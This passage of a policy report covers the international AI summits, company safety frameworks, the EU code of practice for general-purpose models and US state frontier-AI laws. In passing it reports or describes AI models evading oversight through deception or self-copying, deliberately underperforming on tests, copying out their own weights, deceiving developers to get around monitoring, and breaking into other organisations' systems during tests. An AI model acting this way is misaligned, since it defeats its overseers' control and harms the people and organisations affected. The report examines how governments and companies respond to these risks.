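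| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Adoption and investment | About 60 governments and regional bodies | None beyond noting earlier commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and wider access | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 | None; a voluntary library of tools for trustworthy AI |

The UK government under Rishi Sunak called the first summit to plan "the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), countries including China and the United States saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. One cause they named was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a problem that mostly technical researchers had worked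 on until then. They promised research and national policies but set no limits on developers. The next day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies, without China present, and agreed to work together on testing models, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records.

South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit with Britain, ranked innovation and inclusivity equally with safety. The texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) are still the most specific of the series. Ministers described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could "evade human oversight" through deception or by copying themselves without authorisation. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China attended the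 ministers' session but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

In Paris, governments gave safety one short paragraph in their summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which mainly means false and misleading content. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds.

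India was the first host from the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its government turned the discussion towards economic growth and social inclusion, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times (full text in Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*). One line reads like a softened version of one from Bletchley, where governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks. In New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

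The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed this text. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the final number of endorsements as 91, so the declaration that was least demanding of developers received the most support.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The Paris statement had been less successful. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign it, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it.

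The British government agreed with much of the statement but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" which part of the statement the government disagreed with.

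Washington gave no official reason for refusing to sign. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the US delegation reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. So neither government seems to have refused because the statement went too far on safety. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had also joined the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, confirms that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused, though a country can also be missing from the list because its government was slow to decide.

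Vice President Vance gave the clearest account of the American position in his speech on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He warned Europeans that too much regulation could kill a new industry, and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection. *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (The Daily Signal, 2025) includes his qualification that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", which many other reports left out.

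Vance's supporters thought the summits needed this correction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes the earlier meetings as pessimistic and blames interest groups that wanted to slow or pause AI development. Some campaigners did want this, but governments had not agreed to slow anything at Bletchley or Seoul. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

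### How an agenda softens

The summits have no founding treaty, so each host can choose the themes. President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and France as a place to invest in it, and CSIS reports that he secured investment pledges of more than €109 billion. A host can also bring a subject back. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, lists "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as half of the programme. The plan has changed since February, when the Swiss president said that Geneva would concentrate on international law, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

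The other governments have to accept the wording the host proposes, so anything one of them strongly dislikes is likely to come out. The EU could not endorse the Paris statement until its member states had voted on it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that officials extended the vote twice and finished on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. CSIS thinks agreement was harder in Paris because more than 100 countries took part, against about 30 at Bletchley. But the need for consensus cannot explain the whole change, because the Bletchley Declaration also needed the consent of China and the United States, and it mentions catastrophe.

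The summits also lack a permanent secretariat, which matters most for unfinished work. Ministers in Seoul planned to develop risk thresholds for the Paris summit, but no office was responsible for drafting them or asking the French why they were not on the programme. No government broke a commitment, because the ministers had written only of an "ambition" to have proposals ready.

A secretariat would not have stopped the politics from changing, but its staff might have kept the work on thresholds going until governments wanted it again. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes of the change. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Trump had been back in office for three weeks when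 the Paris summit opened.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, sixteen companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks from their models, before the Paris summit. The terms are in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company would define the point at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. If a company could not do so, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies reserved the right to change their approaches, as long as they published their reasons.

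Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

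Several of the published frameworks leave out part of the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42), and Cohere's has neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and a company may do more than it writes down. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have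 scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The vague wording is more worrying than the scores, because most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept their word.

Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks also became weaker after publication, often without a clear explanation. Several companies now judge their risks relative to those of their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company did this, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

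Anthropic, the company with the highest score, made the most important retreat. In 2023 it was the first to publish such a policy, and it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, five days after governments adopted the New Delhi declaration. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

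The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. That may well be true, but it also means that a voluntary pledge is least likely to hold when competition is closest, which is when a pause would set a company back most and might matter most. Anthropic published its new policy, so it probably complied with the wording of the Seoul commitments, but only because they let companies revise almost anything.

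The frameworks have nevertheless outlasted the summit that produced them. California and the EU have both written them into their rules on frontier models, so some companies now have legal reasons to maintain what began as voluntary commitments to the summit's two host governments.

### The institutes after the change of name

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test models and do research for the government. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office. The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name that June.

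The institute did not face cuts after it was renamed. The taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million for an unspecified period, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. Its technical staff grew from around 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by the end of 2025.

The UK institute also continued to publish. Just before the Seoul summit, it had released test results for five unnamed leading models and reported that simple jailbreaks got past the safeguards of all five. The joint tests with its American counterpart followed that winter. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The share of apprentice-level hacking tasks that models could complete had risen from about a tenth in early 2024 to about half. Testers had still found a way past the safeguards of every system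 they tried.

The narrower remit was a small loss for people worried about catastrophic risk, since the institute still studies weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but a larger one for people harmed by biased systems. The institute also expanded into technical alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with partners that included the Canadian institute and Anthropic. In this case governance work led to funding for technical work that might otherwise have competed with it for money.

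The international network of institutes changed in a similar way. The ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley called for the network in Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members ran joint tests, including one of AI agents in 2025. In December 2025 they renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out "safety", a word the American administration disliked, which made it easier for the administration to belong to the network.

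The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Redefining AI governance*, written at the end of 2023, offers one explanation of why the safety institutes kept testing when the summit declarations softened. It distinguishes working together on practical tasks from agreeing on how to govern. Countries have coordinated well on technical standards for AI but agreed much less on ethical ones, because their values differ. Two governments can compare ways of testing a model on chemistry without agreeing on how much risk a company may take.

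### What the summits left behind

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most durable result of Bletchley. The British government planned it there as a "State of the Science" review led by Yoshua Bengio, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, with contributions from about a hundred experts, appeared shortly before the Paris summit. A second edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit, but this time the United States withheld its support.

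Unlike the thresholds, the report had a named chair, a panel of experts nominated by governments, and a secretariat inside the British institute, so its preparation did not depend on the next host. It also makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier both to support and to ignore. Governments at the Paris summit had the report's new account of the dangers but used almost none of it in their statement.

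RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, written after the Paris summit, identifies some encouraging signs in the research presented at side events and in Britain's continued spending on its institute. Whittlestone also favours this sort of work. She recommends building up governments' ability to monitor AI because ministers who care mainly about growth or national security can want it too.

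Governments have had much less success agreeing in advance on how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop. They did not take up the Seoul thresholds in either of the next two summit declarations. The companies set their own limits instead, and the company with the most detailed framework has since made its pledge to pause depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

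## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Companies could rewrite the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but the EU's AI Act is binding. In force since 1 August 2024, it places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act.

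### The law and the voluntary code

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk".

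Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in Verfassungsblog (2025), covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

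The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. By the rule of thumb used for that order, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the Act's threshold after about 24 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1, used about a third of the threshold amount, so the presumption does not cover it. The Commission, the EU's executive, can still designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

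The threshold may also soon cover too many models. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, letting providers contest the presumption quickly, or using criteria other than compute.

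The Act does not explain in detail how a company should assess a systemic risk, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) suggests that they may also face more scrutiny and larger fines than signatories. However, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) stated that following the code was not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

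### From identifying a risk to reporting an incident

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A company starts by writing a framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable, and that estimates when its models will reach the next level of danger. It must approve this framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

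The company then identifies the model's risks. Every company must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could come about.

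Next, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Independent evaluators must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

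The company uses the results to decide whether to go ahead. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers of measurable capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed something or someone may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

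The code sets no common threshold for unacceptable risk. Each company still chooses its own tiers, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. But a company that signs must justify its choice to a regulator, which no company had to do under the Seoul commitments.

Possible safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it to vetted users first. Until the company publishes or deletes the model's weights, it must also protect them from outside attackers, its own staff and the model itself. A model is exempt from this security commitment if it is weaker than one that anyone can download.

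By the time it releases a model, the company gives the AI Office a model report with its reasons for the release, its test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results independently. The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

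The company continues to monitor the model after release. If the model has led to a serious incident, or the company has good reason to suspect it, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
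| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

### What changed between the drafts

Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The experts published three drafts before the final text. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the drafting. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), others welcomed the open process but found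 it too fast and technical for many groups to follow.

Companies campaigned hard against the second draft, which was published in December 2024. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned that "overly prescriptive" rules would hamper innovation in Europe.

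The third draft, released in March 2025, gave companies more control over what they publish. The second draft had encouraged them to publish their frameworks and model reports with sensitive parts removed, but the third limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital-rights group, objected that this made secrecy the default. The July text keeps the limit and requires only summaries. The timing suggests that industry pressure worked, although Dawn reported that EU officials denied the pressure had watered down the code.

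The experts also weakened the provisions on fundamental rights in the third draft and only partly restored them in July. Early drafts treated violations of these rights as a systemic risk, but the third made considering them optional, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*. The experts thought other EU laws dealt with such risks better. CDT replied that those laws mostly cover finished AI systems or the largest online platforms and would miss many models. After the final text appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that companies had "obtained important concessions", according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

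Every signatory must now look for risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four compulsory risks and count only if they are specific to the most advanced capabilities. In its response, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights group WITNESS welcomed the clearer definition of risk but wanted a stronger requirement for outside evaluation.

Two other commitments became looser between March and July. The third draft required companies to meet at least "SL3", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, and higher levels later. The final text lets each company set its own security goal, though it must take account of attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The earlier commitment not to retaliate against workers who warn the authorities became one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". The drafts do not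 show whether lobbying caused either change.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic was also an early signatory. The Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The main benefits of signing are less paperwork and more legal certainty.

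Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. xAI, at least, found the provisions on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on copyright.

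Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Not signing does not exempt these companies from the Act.

### The campaign for delay

The code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared ten weeks late. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. The US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The American government considered the code hostile to innovation, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over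 EU AI Code*. The government later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause before the main remaining duties took effect, in what became known as the "stop the clock" letter. The pause would have covered both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, policing and medical care. Mistral's chief executive signed the letter, although his company signed the code within weeks. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

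The Commission did give way on high-risk systems. In November 2025 it proposed postponing those duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a final version, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The new dates appear in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026):

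| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
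| Ban on AI that generates child abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | None | 2 December 2026 |

Supporters of simplification had their best argument on high-risk systems, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply. A small recruitment software firm would have had to guess what the law required, then perhaps redo the work. Businesses also complained that the Act overlapped with other EU rules, such as those on medical devices.

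Critics replied that people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system would go without the Act's protections for another 16 months. They also feared that one delay would encourage companies to lobby for more.

The case for delaying the model duties was much weaker, because providers had the code from July 2025, a year before enforcement. Caroli and Uuk argued at the time that these rules were ready. The systemic-risk duties also fell on only a few companies, most of them large, and many had promised similar frameworks in Seoul. If the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations grows as the drafters expected, raising the threshold would relieve smaller developers of these duties without exempting the leading ones. No politician can make either change alone, which helped the model rules survive the campaign.

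### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and order them to reduce risks. It can evaluate a model even before release, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is:

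0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it is willing to impose fines of that size. But Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

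The AI Office has set up an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which the code's drafters had asked for in 2025. Businesses that build on someone else's model can also file complaints about its provider. The public has a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties of model providers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks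 with the office. Providers risk fines for incorrect or misleading answers, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

The Commission spoke more bluntly after reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers "to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Their availability could matter legally, because the Act's duties fall on providers that put models on the EU market, and a model can cause harm during internal testing before its developer sells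 it anywhere.

The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. It has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but it also needs its own testers. In July 2025 the code's drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring, as at the British institute. Without enough skilled testers, the AI Office will have to rely largely on what companies report about their own models.

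## State laws on frontier AI after the veto of SB 1047

Like the EU, some US states have legislated for frontier models. The first US laws written specifically for developers of these models came from California, New York and Illinois, and all three grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first version relied on a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains this as a developer's reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and did not come close to having one. That would have been hard to establish with the tests available. The final bill instead required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard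 in negligence law.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely and publish a safety protocol before training began. Before releasing the model or deploying it internally, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes committed by a model with little human oversight. The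 developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member state board would have approved changes to the compute thresholds.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for SB 1047. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), argued that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

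Developers who publish their model weights had a more specific objection to the testing requirements. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, but the tests had to account for how other people might modify the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot undo those modifications or take the model back. Supporters could reply that this was a good reason to test carefully before publishing.

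The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly's total was six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

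Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to rest on evidence, and he pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. Within nine months of the veto, the institute had been renamed and had lost its director and many of its assignments.

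Newsom's objection to regulating models by size gained support when DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that fell far below the bill's compute threshold. His complaint that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting is less convincing, because a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous wherever they use it.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a law that used the same compute threshold and applied most of its duties only to companies with large revenues. The focus on large models therefore cannot by itself explain the veto. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies.

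### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticised SB 1047, led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the group recommended openness about risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer, and argued that developers should have to disclose what they know about their models' risks.

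Wiener wrote these recommendations into SB 53 and then dropped parts of them to reduce opposition. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

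| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test for critical harm before use or release, and record the tests so that others can repeat them | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and a summary of the results for each new model |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must follow its own framework |
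| Shutdown | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Transparency | Publish a redacted safety protocol and show the full text to the Attorney General on request | Publish the framework and a report on each new model; send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
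| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Protects employees who work on the risks |
| Liability | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company had taken enough care. Under SB 53, each company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. This makes frameworks like the ones companies promised in Seoul enforceable, but a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, which SB 53 would not have prevented.

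The difference in penalties is large. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum for a first harmful violation would have been:

0.10 × $100 million = $10 million

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train would have been $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million regardless of training cost, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. The EU can fine a company of about that size up to 3 per cent of its turnover.

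SB 53 also requires companies to report far fewer incidents than SB 1047 would have. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), companies must report the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke into another organisation's computers during a test, as OpenAI and Anthropic models did in 2026, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic, or the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a theft of weights, or an action a model took without a user's request, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

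In return, California gets regular information about models that companies use internally before release. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though companies have a defence if they acted reasonably and in good faith.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to make it more like California's law. The amendments lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

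Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Pritzker said, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

All three laws use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the differences:

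| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

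The laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so it will probably follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere. That weakens the complaint that state laws create an unworkable patchwork, at least for this small group of companies. The federal government has nevertheless tried to override state AI laws.

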